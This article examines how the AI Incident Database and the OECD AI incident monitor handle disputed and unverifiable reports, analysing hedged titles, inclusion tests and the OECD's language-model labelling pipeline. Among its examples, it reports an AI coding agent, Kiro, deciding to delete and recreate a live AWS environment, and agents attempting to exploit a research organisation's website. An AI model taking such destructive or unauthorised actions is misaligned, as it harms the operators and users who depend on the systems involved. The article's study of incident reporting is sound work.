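# How AI Incident Databases Record Disputed and Unverifiable Cases

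## What can be in doubt in a reported AI incident

An AI incident tracker is a public database of events in which an AI system reportedly caused harm or came close to it. Engineers, policy researchers and journalists use them to learn what goes wrong with AI. Many of the cases rest on claims that no court, regulator or investigator has settled, so the people who run a tracker have to decide how to handle cases they cannot check.

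In a fairly ordinary example, the Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had lost a customer-facing system for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers let an AI coding tool called Kiro make changes to it. The newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter. Kiro is an agent, a program that can take actions on its user's behalf, and in The Decoder's retelling it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon employees also told the newspaper about a second outage involving a different tool, Amazon Q Developer. Within hours, Amazon responded with what GeekWire called an "unusually pointed public rebuttal". Amazon described the outage as "an extremely limited event", blamed misconfigured access controls of a kind that can occur "with any developer tool", and called the claim of a second event "entirely false". Engadget's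 *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* also quotes the company as saying it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved". Both sides agree that engineers were using an AI tool, but they disagree about whether the tool caused the first outage and whether the second one happened.

### The two trackers

Two public trackers hold a record of the Kiro outage. Sean McGregor, a machine-learning safety researcher, started one of them, the AI Incident Database, as a spreadsheet in 2018. He developed it with help from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, and later through the Responsible AI Collaborative, an organisation founded to look after it, according to a June 2026 post on the database's site. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors review the submissions. The database lists two editors, McGregor and Daniel Atherton, and credits Atherton alone with contributing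 902 new incidents. The collection held 6,173 reports in May 2026 (McGregor 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). By 19 September, the highest record number on its front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, was 1697. The true count of incidents is probably a little lower, because editors retire some numbers when they merge duplicates.

The other tracker is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation with 38 member states. An OECD expert group develops it with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, according to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and passes on events related to AI, which language models then sort. The front page, OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, showed about 19,660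 incidents and hazards on 5 December 2026, up from about 19,533 when its newest entry was four days older. That is more than eleven times the AI Incident Database's total, but the two totals measure different things because the OECD includes warnings about harm that has not happened and uses software to select entries.

### Reports, events and records

Every incident in a tracker involves reports, an event and a record. A report is one source document, such as a news article, a court filing or an official notice. The event is whatever happened. The record is the tracker's entry for that event, with a title, a date and a short description, built from one or more reports. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, call the report evidence and the record "an editorial synthesis". The Kiro outage is one event, and the AI Incident Database's *Kiro*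 page lists one record of it, Incident 1442, with five reports attached.

Doubt can enter at any of these layers. Several reports may rest on the same evidence. The Decoder and Engadget both repeated what the Financial Times's sources had told it, so all three articles rely on the same people. Editors also make choices when they record an incident. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) has the date 15 December 2025, which an editor's note marks as approximate because the reporting only placed the outage in mid-December.

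The OECD's record of the same affair, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), has a worse problem, because it gives a version of events that neither the accusers nor Amazon put forward. According to its machine-written summary, AWS had "at least two outages" after Kiro made "unauthorized changes". But The Decoder reports that the Financial Times's sources linked the second outage to Amazon Q Developer and said engineers had allowed Kiro to make the changes. Readers who want to know how well the press supported the story have to go back to the reports.

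### Five questions that can be open separately

At least five questions about a reported incident can be open, each independently of the rest, but people tend to call the whole case disputed when only one or two are. Three of the examples below come from *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), which lists the 148 records that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026.

- Did the event happen? Amazon denies that any second event affected AWS.
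- Did anyone use an AI system? A white paper from South Africa's Home Affairs department reportedly included fictitious references "believed to be AI-generated" (Incident 1548).
- Did the system make a difference to the harm? A patient had a stroke during sinus surgery in May 2023, and the allegation is that an AI-enabled navigation system, TruDi, contributed to it (Incident 1528).
- Who built or used the system? A humanoid robot that reportedly kicked a boy at a demonstration in Xinjiang was "likely" a Unitree G1 (Incident 1536).
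- How great was the harm? The same AWS outage was a 13-hour loss of a customer-facing system or "an extremely limited event", depending on who describes it.

Doubt about who used an AI system can be as serious as doubt about who made it. Incident 1263, in the AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* listing, concerns a cyber-espionage campaign that ran on Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic. The model is not in question, but the statement that a Chinese state-linked group was operating it comes from Anthropic.

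Whether the system made a difference is usually the hardest of the five to settle, because it depends on what would have happened without the system. Atherton and McGregor count a system as implicated if, without it, the harm would probably not have occurred in substantially the same way. The system need not be the only cause or the main one. On that test, "user error" does not clear Kiro, because the outage may have required both an engineer setting permissions too wide and the tool deleting the environment. Amazon's better argument is that this sort of access error happens with any tool. Kiro made no difference if an engineer working by hand with the same permissions would also have brought the service down, but it made nearly all the difference if the engineer would have patched the environment instead of deleting it. Amazon's public post does not settle this, though the internal postmortem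 that Amazon reportedly wrote might.

### Unconfirmed, disputed and unverifiable

A claim is unconfirmed when nobody has established it but evidence that would settle it may still appear. In Incident 1552, a Tesla driver reportedly said that a driver-assistance mode was on during a fatal crash at a home in Texas. Data from the car could confirm or refute this. A database should record such a claim provisionally, note when it was last checked, and check it again later. Otherwise, the word "reportedly" may remain in the record years after an investigator has published the answer.

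A claim is disputed when one party asserts it and another denies it. More time may not settle the dispute, since Amazon and the Financial Times's sources could go on disagreeing indefinitely. The record should include both accounts and name who gave each. The tracker also has to decide how much weight to give a denial. Denials are easy to issue, and a rule that struck out every denied claim would let the accused company or government remove any accusation against it. Ignoring denials would be no better, because some accusations are false.

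A claim is unverifiable when outsiders cannot expect to obtain evidence that would settle it. Incident 1492 concerns a "purportedly AI-enabled targeting system" and a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school. Evidence of what the system proposed, and what officers did with the proposal, would be in military files. Marking such a claim as pending would wrongly suggest that an answer is coming. The tracker has to decide on what terms to include the case, and preferably let database users count such cases separately. If it left them all out, the more secretive the user of an AI system was, the better that user's record would look.

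These labels can overlap, since a claim may be both disputed and unverifiable. Calling a claim unverifiable rather than unconfirmed is a forecast that the evidence needed to settle it will not come out, and that forecast can be wrong. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) described a wider run of Amazon outages. Amazon said that only one of them involved AI, and that its cause was unrelated to AI. Internal documents that CNBC and the Financial Times saw had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, the reference to AI disappeared from the document before the meeting that was to discuss it. Outsiders had no reason to expect to see that draft. It does not prove that AI caused the outages, since a company may cut a line because it is wrong, but it showed that further documents could answer a question that had looked closed to outsiders.

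### What the trackers mean by an incident

The two trackers build doubt into their definitions differently.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | An "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is "implicated" | An event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm |
| Harm that has not happened | Issue: an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected" | Hazard: an event that "could plausibly lead to" an incident |
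| Harm to what | People, property or the environment | Health, critical infrastructure, legal and human rights, property, communities or the environment |

The word "alleged" is deliberate. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, wanted definitions that could "accommodate uncertain and incomplete reporting about incidents". In a blog post on the same proposal, McGregor and colleagues wrote that most decisions depend on whether someone alleges that the event meets the criteria. An editor can therefore call the Kiro outage an incident without deciding who is right.

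The OECD's definition has no such word. Taken literally, it makes the outage an incident only if Kiro did lead to the disruption, which Amazon denies. The OECD does not try to establish this, and it states on its methodology page that it does not independently verify the news it draws on. Its label therefore presents as fact something supported only by press coverage. In one entry, the monitor's machine-written explanation described an account of job losses as "unverified and anonymous", but the OECD label was still AI incident, on the ground that the account clearly linked the system to the harm.

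The labels "hazard" and "issue" do not mean that a reported incident might be untrue. A hazard is an event that could lead to harm, and there may be no doubt that the event happened. When the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, warned of catastrophic AI risks in December 2026, the OECD monitor filed the speech as a hazard. In practice, uncertainty does affect how these categories are used. One machine-written explanation on the OECD site, about a security advisory, bases the conclusion that there was "no realized harm yet" on the statement that AI involvement in recent attacks "has not been confirmed". This does not follow, because an attack can do a lot of harm whether or not the attackers used AI.

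By 2022 the editors of the AI Incident Database had received at least nine reports of facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians, which they held back until somebody could point to a known misidentification. McGregor and colleagues suggested recording such reports as issues. But the definition of an issue, which includes the phrase "yet to occur or be detected", does not distinguish a system that has misidentified nobody from one whose mistakes no outsider has been able to see.

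### Earlier recorders of contested events

The founders of the AI Incident Database looked to aviation. The database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* notes that aviation's official database draws on flight logs and expert investigations. AI trackers have no investigators to send, so war is a closer comparison. Conflict-event datasets, such as the Uppsala Conflict Data Program and ACLED (Armed Conflict Location and Event Data), list individual battles and attacks with their dates, places and deaths. Casualty recorders, among them Iraq Body Count, Airwars and the UN human rights office, document civilian deaths case by case. These projects ran into disputed and unverifiable cases before AI trackers did because war produces so many of them. Armies and armed groups blame one another for the same deaths, each side has reasons to inflate or hide losses, and outsiders often cannot reach the site. Iraq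 Body Count began in 2003, fifteen years before McGregor's spreadsheet.

AI incident trackers and organizations that document war handle doubtful cases in four ways. The AI Incident Database includes them as allegations, in hedged wording. The OECD monitor follows the news coverage. The UN human rights office and Iraq Body Count include only cases whose evidence meets a set standard of proof. Conflict-event datasets and Airwars include doubtful cases and record the doubt, either in separate fields or as a certainty grade, which rates how well the evidence supports a claim.

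## Recording the allegation in cautious words: the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database accepts doubtful cases, and its editors word the entries to show the doubt. Version 2 of Atherton and McGregor's editors' guide, dated 1 October 2026, opens with the principle that the database records publicly documented allegations of harm or near harm and "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim". Editors must distinguish allegations from established facts in what they write, and a title is not "a finding of legal liability or technical causation".

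### The case for recording allegations

Recording allegations before a verdict lets a database warn people early, when warnings are most useful. Incident 1259 concerns a 23-year-old user in Texas who died by suicide in July 2025, allegedly encouraged by ChatGPT. The record was in the database by the end of January 2026. A tracker that waited for a verdict would probably have had nothing on the case for years, while other people went on using the same kind of chatbot. In a November 2025 post on a group of similar cases, Atherton acknowledged that causality is "not always established" but argued that the records "still matter" because they show how a chatbot can become part of a crisis.

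The two editors also lack the means to investigate. They have no power to demand a company's logs or question its engineers. The highest record number in the AI Incident Database also rose by about two a day, from 1618 at the end of July to 1828 on the front page in mid-November.

Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) add in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that uncertainty has not stopped incident reporting in aviation or cybersecurity. But in those fields somebody can usually check an early report, which is not true of most AI incidents. A claim that enters the database as an allegation may therefore remain one permanently.

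This policy can harm the accused, because the database may publish an accusation that turns out to be false. Among other safeguards in the guide, Atherton and McGregor warn editors against accepting weak allegations that fit what they already believe about a company, a country or a technology. They advise editors to ask what evidence would change the classification and to look for contrary reporting.

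### Two briefs in Nebraska

Two recent Nebraska Supreme Court cases show how the guide handles a disputed claim. In each, a lawyer filed an appeal brief citing cases that do not exist. Under the guide, a fabricated citation can be an incident once it enters a consequential legal document such as a court filing, but it is normally just an error if someone catches it in a private draft.

The court decided State v. Smith on 4 December 2026. According to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026), the brief contained two fictitious citations. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked them properly and could not explain where they came from, but said that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that part of the brief. The court struck the citations and the arguments that relied on them and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel, but did not determine where the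 citations came from.

On this evidence, State v. Smith should stay out of the AI Incident Database. The guide's inclusion test requires five things: a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence. The case meets the event requirement and arguably the harm requirement, since the court had to deal with a defective filing. It fails the AI system requirement because no source establishes that AI was involved, though the editor need not know the exact model. An editor who is unsure should keep the source document and ask for a review instead of guessing.

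Another tracker, Axis Intelligence, listed State v. Smith among 48 incidents and named generative AI as the AI system, although its entry also reported the lawyer's denial. Its published method excludes judgments that identify false citations without establishing their origin, and Newsroom America could not find out whether a person or software had made the mistake. A written rule for inclusion evidently does not guarantee that the people recording cases will follow it.

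The other case, the Nebraska Supreme Court's *Prososki v. Regan*, was a divorce appeal. One side's brief had numerous false or inaccurate citations, and the other side said generative AI had produced them. The court struck the brief, dismissed the appeal and referred the lawyer for discipline. It called the brief "potentially AI-generated" in its opinion, according to Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026). In April, News Channel Nebraska's *Nebraska attorney faces suspension over alleged AI use* (2026) reported that the lawyer denied using AI, despite 57 errors in 63 citations. A week later the court suspended him after he admitted using it. Jimenez (2026) reports the admission in *Nebraska Supreme Court Suspends Omaha Lawyer Over AI Divorce Brief*, a post on a divorce-law site that relies on a local broadcaster.

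Under the guide, an editor could probably have recorded the Prososki case in March, before any admission. The guide uses "establish" more loosely than the word suggests. Atherton and McGregor write that a "credible attribution" can establish AI involvement, as can an explicit admission or a technical description. They also name disputed AI involvement as a proper subject for an editor's note, so a denial does not keep a case out.

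The two cases differ in the number of errors, but the important difference for the database is that somebody in Prososki had blamed AI. This fits a database of allegations, but it also means that a case with false citations may be included or left out depending on whether the other side blamed AI.

To judge causation, editors apply the guide's but-for question, which is whether the harm would probably have happened even without the AI. In Prososki, the answer is easy once the lawyer has admitted using AI. Jimenez counts 20 invented cases among the 57 defective citations, and a careless person working by hand might misquote 20 cases but is unlikely to make them up. Before the admission, the question did not help editors, because it assumes that AI was used. In the Kiro case, both sides accept that engineers used the tool, so the dispute about the first outage is entirely over whether it would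 have happened anyway.

### Choosing sources and wording

An editor who accepts a case picks a baseline report, the source that best establishes the event, the AI's role, the harm and the date. Atherton and McGregor rank the candidates:

1. a primary public document, such as a court filing, regulator's notice or company disclosure
2. an independent report with clear sourcing and a stable public address
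3. a specialised or local source with facts that no one else has
4. a firsthand social media post, if it is the only direct evidence and the editor can preserve or corroborate it

When two reports are equally good, the guide tells editors to prefer the earliest one outside a paywall and to avoid rewrites that add no reporting. These preferences conflict in the Kiro case, because the original reporting appeared in the Financial Times, a subscription newspaper, and several of the free articles mostly retell it. Amazon's rebuttal is a primary document, so it ranks high as evidence of what Amazon said, but the guide warns that institutions can be "self-protective about responsibility" in such documents. According to the guide, the strongest records often combine a primary source with independent journalism.

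The guide then matches the wording of the title to the state of the evidence, and the Prososki case went through most of the stages. When the only evidence was the other side's claim, the title would have needed "allegedly", "reportedly", "purportedly" or "was alleged to have". Titles about pending lawsuits need the same caution. After the lawyer's admission, an editor should state the admitted event directly and use cautious wording only for what is still contested, such as the extent of the harm. When a court or regulator formally finds a violation, the editor states the finding directly and names the body where that is useful. If the parties settle without an admission, the wrongdoing remains alleged.

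Under a separate rule, editors should attribute the verdict when the authenticity of an image, video or audio recording is disputed. The guide's model wording, "Video Reportedly Identified as AI-Generated", does not name who identified the video, which is the main thing a reader would want to know.

The database's titles have no wording for a denial. Amazon denies that the second outage happened, but a title about it would contain "reportedly", just as it would if the company had never replied, so a reader who sees only titles cannot tell a disputed claim from an unanswered one. The denial can go into the description, a paragraph of about 500 characters whose template ends with a slot for a response or qualifier "when important".

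Atherton and McGregor write that a detector's output alone "may not be sufficient" to state as fact that something is AI-generated. Editors must also check that a source actually calls the material AI-generated, since it may only suspect this or rely on an unreliable detector. The guide does not name acceptable tools or set an error rate, so editors have to judge each case. Verdicts from AI tools can be wrong. In the database's Incident 1495, Grok, the chatbot on X, reportedly classified a genuine video of the Israeli prime minister as a deepfake.

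An editor can record remaining doubt in the editor's note, a free-text field. The template for uncertainty about AI consists of "AI involvement is attributed to [source]" and a statement that nobody has publicly identified the model or developer. This wording suits a case where the tool is unknown, but not Prososki in March, when the lawyer denied using any tool. The guide is also not quite consistent on whether a note is necessary. The field is optional and editors are supposed to use it sparingly, but the final checklist makes a brief record of uncertainty about date or classification a condition for publishing.

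### When later reporting reverses the story

Sometimes the evidence that AI was involved comes into doubt, as in the guide's examples of a forged forensic report and a disputed deepfake finding. Editors should then pause work on the case or revise the record to show the uncertainty, and should not keep a confident claim about AI just because an earlier source made it. If nothing supports AI involvement any longer, the record "may need to be reclassified or removed".

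This standard is reasonable. The database removes a record only if later reporting undermines a core premise of the case, so the accused cannot get one removed just by denying the allegation. If the lawyer in Prososki had produced drafts showing that an assistant had invented the citations, the database would have had to remove the record.

When editors merge two duplicate records, the retired number redirects to the surviving one, but Atherton and McGregor describe no equivalent marker for a record that editors remove because the AI claim failed. They do tell editors to correct errors transparently, but a note attached to a deleted record is not much use. The share of hedged allegations that later turn out to be false is the best single measure of how far to trust the rest, and deleting the false ones makes that share hard to work out. A researcher could still compare two dated exports of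 the database and look for record numbers that had disappeared.

### Unavailable and unattainable facts

Two years before Version 2, the editors wrote that their method had a gap here. Paeth and colleagues reviewed more than 750 incidents and identified four recurring difficulties for editors. Three come from how a database divides events into incidents: harms with no clear start or end, the same failure happening to many people, and harms to society at large. The fourth is uncertainty about the facts, which they consider more fundamental because a better data model would not remove it.

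They distinguish between unavailable and unattainable facts. An unavailable fact is one that the person collecting reports doesn't have, though the developer may know it. The database works from public material such as news stories and legal allegations, which often do not cover how a system was set up or how many people it affected. An unattainable fact is one that nobody can recover. A company may not have logged what its system did, or somebody may have destroyed the logs. Customers may also have adapted the system in ways its developer cannot see. A law requiring companies to report incidents would therefore fill some gaps but not all of them.

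The Kiro outage involves both unavailable and unattainable facts. Amazon's internal postmortem is unavailable to outsiders, and what an engineer would have done that day without Kiro is unattainable because even Amazon cannot know it. An unavailable fact may be only unconfirmed, if its holder is likely to release it, or unverifiable, if the holder is a military that never will. Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts by who could know them, so an editor still has to guess whether the people who know a fact will release it.

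They class causation itself as something that cannot be established, since it depends on what would have happened without the system. Yet the but-for question that decides whether a case enters the database depends on the same thing. The guide addresses this by using the word "probably", so editors need only judge likelihood, which they can do for many cases.

In 2024 Paeth and colleagues wrote that the core editing method "does not explicitly address such uncertainty" and left that to add-on classification schemes, such as the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy. Version 2 of the editing guide, by two of the paper's five authors, does address it. The guide now has a question about adequate evidence, wording for each state of the evidence, a note for doubts about AI and a rule for reversals. Apart from the rules on admission and removal, these all express uncertainty in prose.

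### What the hedge words tell a reader

If the database uses wording to express doubt, the wording has to vary with the doubt. This is easiest to check in the titles. Atherton listed the 108 added from November 2025 to January 2026 and the 148 added from May to July 2026. The table covers these, the 13 incident titles that Paeth and colleagues cited in 2024, and the five on the front page in mid-November 2026. It counts a title as hedged if it contains "allegedly", "reportedly", "purportedly" or a related form, including the verb "allege".

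| Titles | Total | Hedged | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited by Paeth and colleagues, 2024 | 13 | 3 | 10 |
| Added November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 | 107 | 1 |
| Added May to July 2026 | 148 | 142 | 6 |
| Front page, mid-November 2026 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The only unhedged title in the winter batch is that of Incident 1336, on the use of deepfake videos by the BJP, India's governing party, in the 2020 Delhi election. In the summer batch, 142 of 148 titles (96%) are hedged. About two in five titles in each batch contain at least two hedge words.

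The 2024 figures are a small sample, picked to illustrate other points, and editors may have changed some of those titles since. Still, they suggest that near-universal hedging is a recent house style, since titles such as "Tesla's Autopilot Misidentified the Moon as Yellow Stop Light" were normal then. Comparing the share of hedged titles across years would therefore mostly measure the editors' habits.

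The summer titles also use "reportedly" for very different situations. In Incident 1552, it applies to a Tesla driver's account of a crash, which data from the car might confirm or refute. In Incident 1492, it applies to a claim about the targeting system and the Iranian school, which outsiders probably cannot settle. In Incident 1533, "Four Lawyers Reportedly Sanctioned", it applies to a court's action, yet two other records (Incidents 1576 and 1577) state the sanctions directly. Since sanctions are a matter of public record in every case, the difference in wording seems to depend on who wrote the title or when.

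Some hedges cover facts that an editor could check. Incident 1308 concerns an academic book with "Purportedly Nonexistent or Incorrect Citations", and anyone can look up whether a cited paper exists. Two records about lawsuits against Perplexity, an AI search company, hedge different things. The title of Incident 1294 states as fact that the New York Times is suing Perplexity and hedges only the accusation, "for Allegedly Using Copyrighted Content". The title of Incident 1298 casts doubt on whether the lawsuit exists by describing Perplexity as "Reportedly Accused in Federal Lawsuit of Purported Copyright Infringement".

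A careful reader can sometimes learn from the hedges which claim an editor doubted. In the most common pattern, "purportedly" goes with the claim that AI made something and "reportedly" with what happened next. But the editors do not follow this pattern consistently. Several titles about Kosovo have "Reported AI-Generated Videos", for example, and the guide lists all three words in the same row of its table without distinguishing them.

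Three titles, two in the winter batch and one in the summer batch, do better by naming the accuser, as in "Shilpa Shetty Alleges AI-Enabled Impersonation". This takes no more space than an adverb and shows the reader who made the claim.

### Whether Version 2 fixes this

The rule that editors should state admitted and adjudicated facts directly is the right fix for entries that hedge court sanctions. If editors follow it, a missing hedge will mean that somebody with authority or inside knowledge has confirmed the event, so the remaining hedges will be more informative. At least four titles in the summer batch would have to change because they cast doubt on a conviction or a sanction (Incidents 1533, 1560, 1571 and 1600).

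The guide has an example of the change. In August, the database's title for Incident 1558 was "Sullivan & Cromwell Reportedly Filed Emergency Bankruptcy Motion Containing AI-Generated Legal Errors". The model title for the same case in Version 2 omits "reportedly" and describes the law firm's motion as having "Contained AI-Generated Legal Errors".

The early evidence from after October is mixed. On the front page of the AI Incident Database in mid-November, the titles of Incidents 1825 and 1828 are unhedged. Incident 1825 is about a self-driving bus that struck a stone wall in Toyooka, Japan, and its source is a notice from the city. Incident 1828 is about AI agents run by a safety-testing firm, Trajectory Labs, that attempted to exploit the website of the research organisation Epoch AI, which published the account itself. The title of Incident 1824 correctly uses "allegedly", because prosecutors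 have indicted the Taiwanese fraud ring involved but no court has convicted it. But the title of Incident 1823 still uses "reportedly", although its source is a notice from the hospital concerned, Weill Cornell Medicine, acknowledging unauthorised use of patient information. These titles are too few to show a trend.

Even perfect compliance with the rule about admissions and findings would leave most titles hedged, because most incidents involve no admission or court ruling. By Atherton's grouping, 52 of the 148 summer records concern scams or political influence operations, whose operators are often anonymous. Among these, the rule does not distinguish cases with excellent evidence from those with only one victim's impression of a video.

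Cautious wording also favours companies that deny things. If a company publishes an honest account of its own failure, the title will state the failure as fact, while a company that disputes everything keeps its "allegedly", possibly for ever. Each title is accurate taken alone, but a reader who scans a list of them may think worse of the more candid company.

Older titles will change slowly. Atherton and McGregor apply Version 2 to new records and to those that editors are revising, and they want any broad clean-up to be a planned project. Their priorities for audits include overconfident titles but not overcautious ones.

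### No field for certainty

The AI Incident Database records this doubt only in text. Each record has a title, a date, a description, an editor's note, the attached reports, and lists of the alleged developers, alleged deployers, harmed parties and implicated systems. The labels for the developer, deployer and harmed party lists all include the word "alleged", so a company that has confessed is labeled the same way as one that has not commented. There is no separate field for how certain the claim of AI involvement is, or for whether anyone denies it.

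Users can search the text and metadata of every incident, according to the AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries*. But a search for "allegedly" or "reportedly" will return most recent records and miss many older ones, regardless of how strong their evidence is. A search of the editor's notes will find doubts only where an editor chose to record them, and editors use no standard wording. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy marks its entries as known or potential, but it deals with the technical causes of failures and in 2024 covered only 188 incidents. Anyone counting the records in which the accused party denies using AI would have to open them one at a time.

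## Letting news coverage set the label: the OECD monitor

Two people edit the AI Incident Database, and readers depend on their wording to know how doubtful a case is. The OECD monitor has no editors. Software gathers news stories about AI, language models sort them, and each entry gets the label that fits most of its coverage.

### The case for an automatic monitor

When the OECD launched the monitor, it promised "real-time evidence to support policy and regulatory decisions". Volunteers who send in articles by hand cannot provide that for the whole world. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), which McGregor co-wrote, reports that 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of the AI Incident Database's 5,866 submissions at the time, and that most contributors had simply come across an article and passed it on. The database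 can easily miss incidents that this group does not read about.

Software can cover a wider range of news than volunteers can. In early December 2026, the front page of the OECD's *AIM* had entries on cheating at a South Korean high school, a copyright dispute over dress fabric in Ho Chi Minh City and phishing emails in Hungarian. A volunteer who reads mostly English would probably have seen none of these stories.

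The other argument for automation is consistency. Some titles in the AI Incident Database use hedged wording for court sanctions and others present them as fact, apparently depending on who wrote them. The OECD's software applies the same instructions to every story, and no editor's opinion of a company affects the result.

But under the same instructions, the software does not always label similar cases the same way, as two entries that mention no actual attack show. In July 2026 it labelled a security flaw in six AI coding assistants an incident, although the flaw was only "potentially enabling" attacks, according to the summary. In December it labelled security gaps in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models a hazard, because no direct harm had occurred.

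Nobody outside the OECD can tell how common such slips are. For the classifier that the monitor used until November 2024, the OECD's *Event Registry data* gives a precision of 89% and a recall of 90%, meaning that about one in ten of the items it flagged did not describe an AI incident, and it missed about one in ten that did. The OECD's methodology page has no such figures for the language models that replaced it, though they would not be hard to produce. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) also used a language model to code thousands of AI incidents, and compared its work with a human coder's on 100 of them. Agreement was 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

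### From news stories to an entry

Since November 2024, according to the OECD, the software has worked in five steps:

1. Event Registry, the news platform, groups articles about the same happening into a cluster. The software retrieves clusters that carry AI-related tags, such as "machine learning", "facial recognition" or "self-driving car".
2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each cluster and discards those that seem unrelated to AI incidents and hazards. A larger model, GPT-4o, labels the rest as incident, hazard or unrelated.
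3. The models repeat this for each article in the cluster, reading the article itself instead of the summary. The cluster takes the most common label among its articles.
4. A third model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and fills in details such as the country and type of harm. It works from three articles, each from a different outlet, which the software picks by the outlet's ranking in its own country.
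5. The software finds the ten existing entries whose summaries are most similar to the new one, and o3-mini judges whether any of them belong together. If not, the cluster becomes a new entry.

The OECD estimates that its monitor processes about 1,000 clusters of news articles a day. It puts the number that become entries at around 10 a day in one passage and 30 in another. The total on the front page rose by about 23 a day between early July and early December. By any of these figures, the models reject more than 95% of the clusters, and the OECD does not publish the rejected ones.

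At the start of December 2026, the methodology page still named these three OpenAI models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, but the page may be out of date. It lists three possible labels, while the explanations that accompany recent entries also rule out two that it does not mention, "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use". The OECD may have changed the categories without updating the page, and it may have done the same with the models.

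### Counting articles

The OECD illustrates the majority rule with a cluster of three articles. GPT-4o first labels the cluster an incident based on its summary, but when the models read the articles, they label two of them hazards. The entry's label therefore changes to hazard.

This is a sensible check on a misleading summary, but a poor way to weigh evidence, because every article gets one vote whatever its sources. If the two hazard articles were early stories about a risky product, and the third reported a coroner's finding that the product had killed somebody, the third would be outvoted despite having the best evidence. Retold stories also count as separate votes. The Decoder and Engadget both retold the Financial Times's story about Kiro, so the same four anonymous sources could have supplied three votes.

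The published rule also leaves some cases unclear. If the models label three articles in a five-article cluster "unrelated" and two "incident", the most common label is "unrelated" and the cluster should drop out. Yet the OECD writes that a cluster becomes unrelated if none of its articles describes an incident or hazard, which suggests that two incident articles would be enough to keep it in. The OECD does not explain what happens in a tie.

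The entry shows only the winning label, so a vote of two to one looks the same as a vote of thirty to none. Publishing the split would take almost no work, but it would show only how consistently the articles describe the harm as past or future. Articles can be consistent on that and still differ on whether the story is true.

### An unproven claim of past harm

The OECD separates incidents from hazards by whether the harm has happened or only could happen. Somebody's unproven claim that harm has already happened fits neither. To call it an incident is to assume that the claim is true. "Hazard" is wrong because the claim is about the past, and "unrelated" would remove the case altogether. In practice the models tend to choose "incident". Four entries that OECD's *AIM* dated 8 or 9 July 2026 all have that label:

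| Entry | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, a chatbot company, fails to protect minors' data in Italy | A €158,000 fine from the Italian privacy authority |
| AI-aided romance scams cost elderly Americans over $8 million | The allegations of US prosecutors |
| AI systems at the Mayo Clinic compromise patient privacy | A lawsuit by a former employee |
| Claude Fable 5 replaces a company's developers | An anonymous post on Reddit |

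The Reddit entry has by far the weakest basis. Its title is "AI System Claude Fable 5 Leads to Mass Developer Layoffs at Software Company", but the summary more carefully attributes the story to a viral post. The post claimed that a mid-sized company had laid off over 90% of its developers and kept eight, because Anthropic's model could do most of the work. The entry names neither the poster nor the company, so nobody can check the claim and no company has reason to deny it.

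The model labelled the entry an incident even though its published explanation described the information as "unverified and anonymous". The reason given was that the description "clearly links the AI system's use to realized harm". This bases the label on how clearly somebody makes an accusation, when it should depend on how well the evidence supports it. An invented story that blames AI outright will therefore be labelled an incident more easily than a careful report that leaves the cause open.

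The Mayo Clinic entry has a different weakness. A former director of research operations alleges that the clinic fired her for raising concerns about its AI systems. According to the entry's explanation, compromised standards "could lead to faulty medical decisions", which describes a hazard, but "the presence of a lawsuit" is part of the reason for labeling the case an incident. A lawsuit shows only that someone has made the claim. This one is mainly about retaliation, so a court might rule for her without deciding whether any AI system harmed a patient.

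Sometimes an entry expresses doubt in one part and drops it in another. The summary of the romance scam case describes the defendant as "allegedly using AI tools", but the explanation below it treats the use of AI as something the article "explicitly states".

The search form that the OECD offered in September 2026 had filters for country, industry, harm type and affected group, among others, but none for how certain a claim is or whether anybody denies it. The incident label has also become harder to find. Each entry had a severity line in July, but by December the front page no longer showed one, so readers have to look for the label in the explanation.

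The layoffs entry suggests a simple improvement. A model that can write "unverified and anonymous" in a paragraph could presumably also put that judgement in a separate, searchable field.

### Denials that arrive after the fourth day

Event Registry supplies articles for four days after it first registers a story. The OECD chose this window to capture the peak of coverage, and warns that later articles are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event".

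A denial published within the four days joins the right cluster but has little effect. An article that reports both the accusation and the denial still describes a harm, so the models will probably still label it an incident. o3-mini currently writes each summary only once, when the OECD adds the entry, so the summary includes the denial only if one of the three chosen articles already contains it. Amazon answered the Kiro story within hours, but many companies and governments take longer.

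If a denial appears on the tenth day, Event Registry will probably put it in a new cluster. The models may then reject it as unrelated or as complementary information, a category that the explanations reserve for responses and updates. They may instead label it an incident, which gives the same affair a second entry, or the merging step may attach it to the original entry without changing the summary. The OECD describes no step for rewriting or withdrawing an entry when a story is discredited, so the original accusation will probably stay on the site unchanged in each case.

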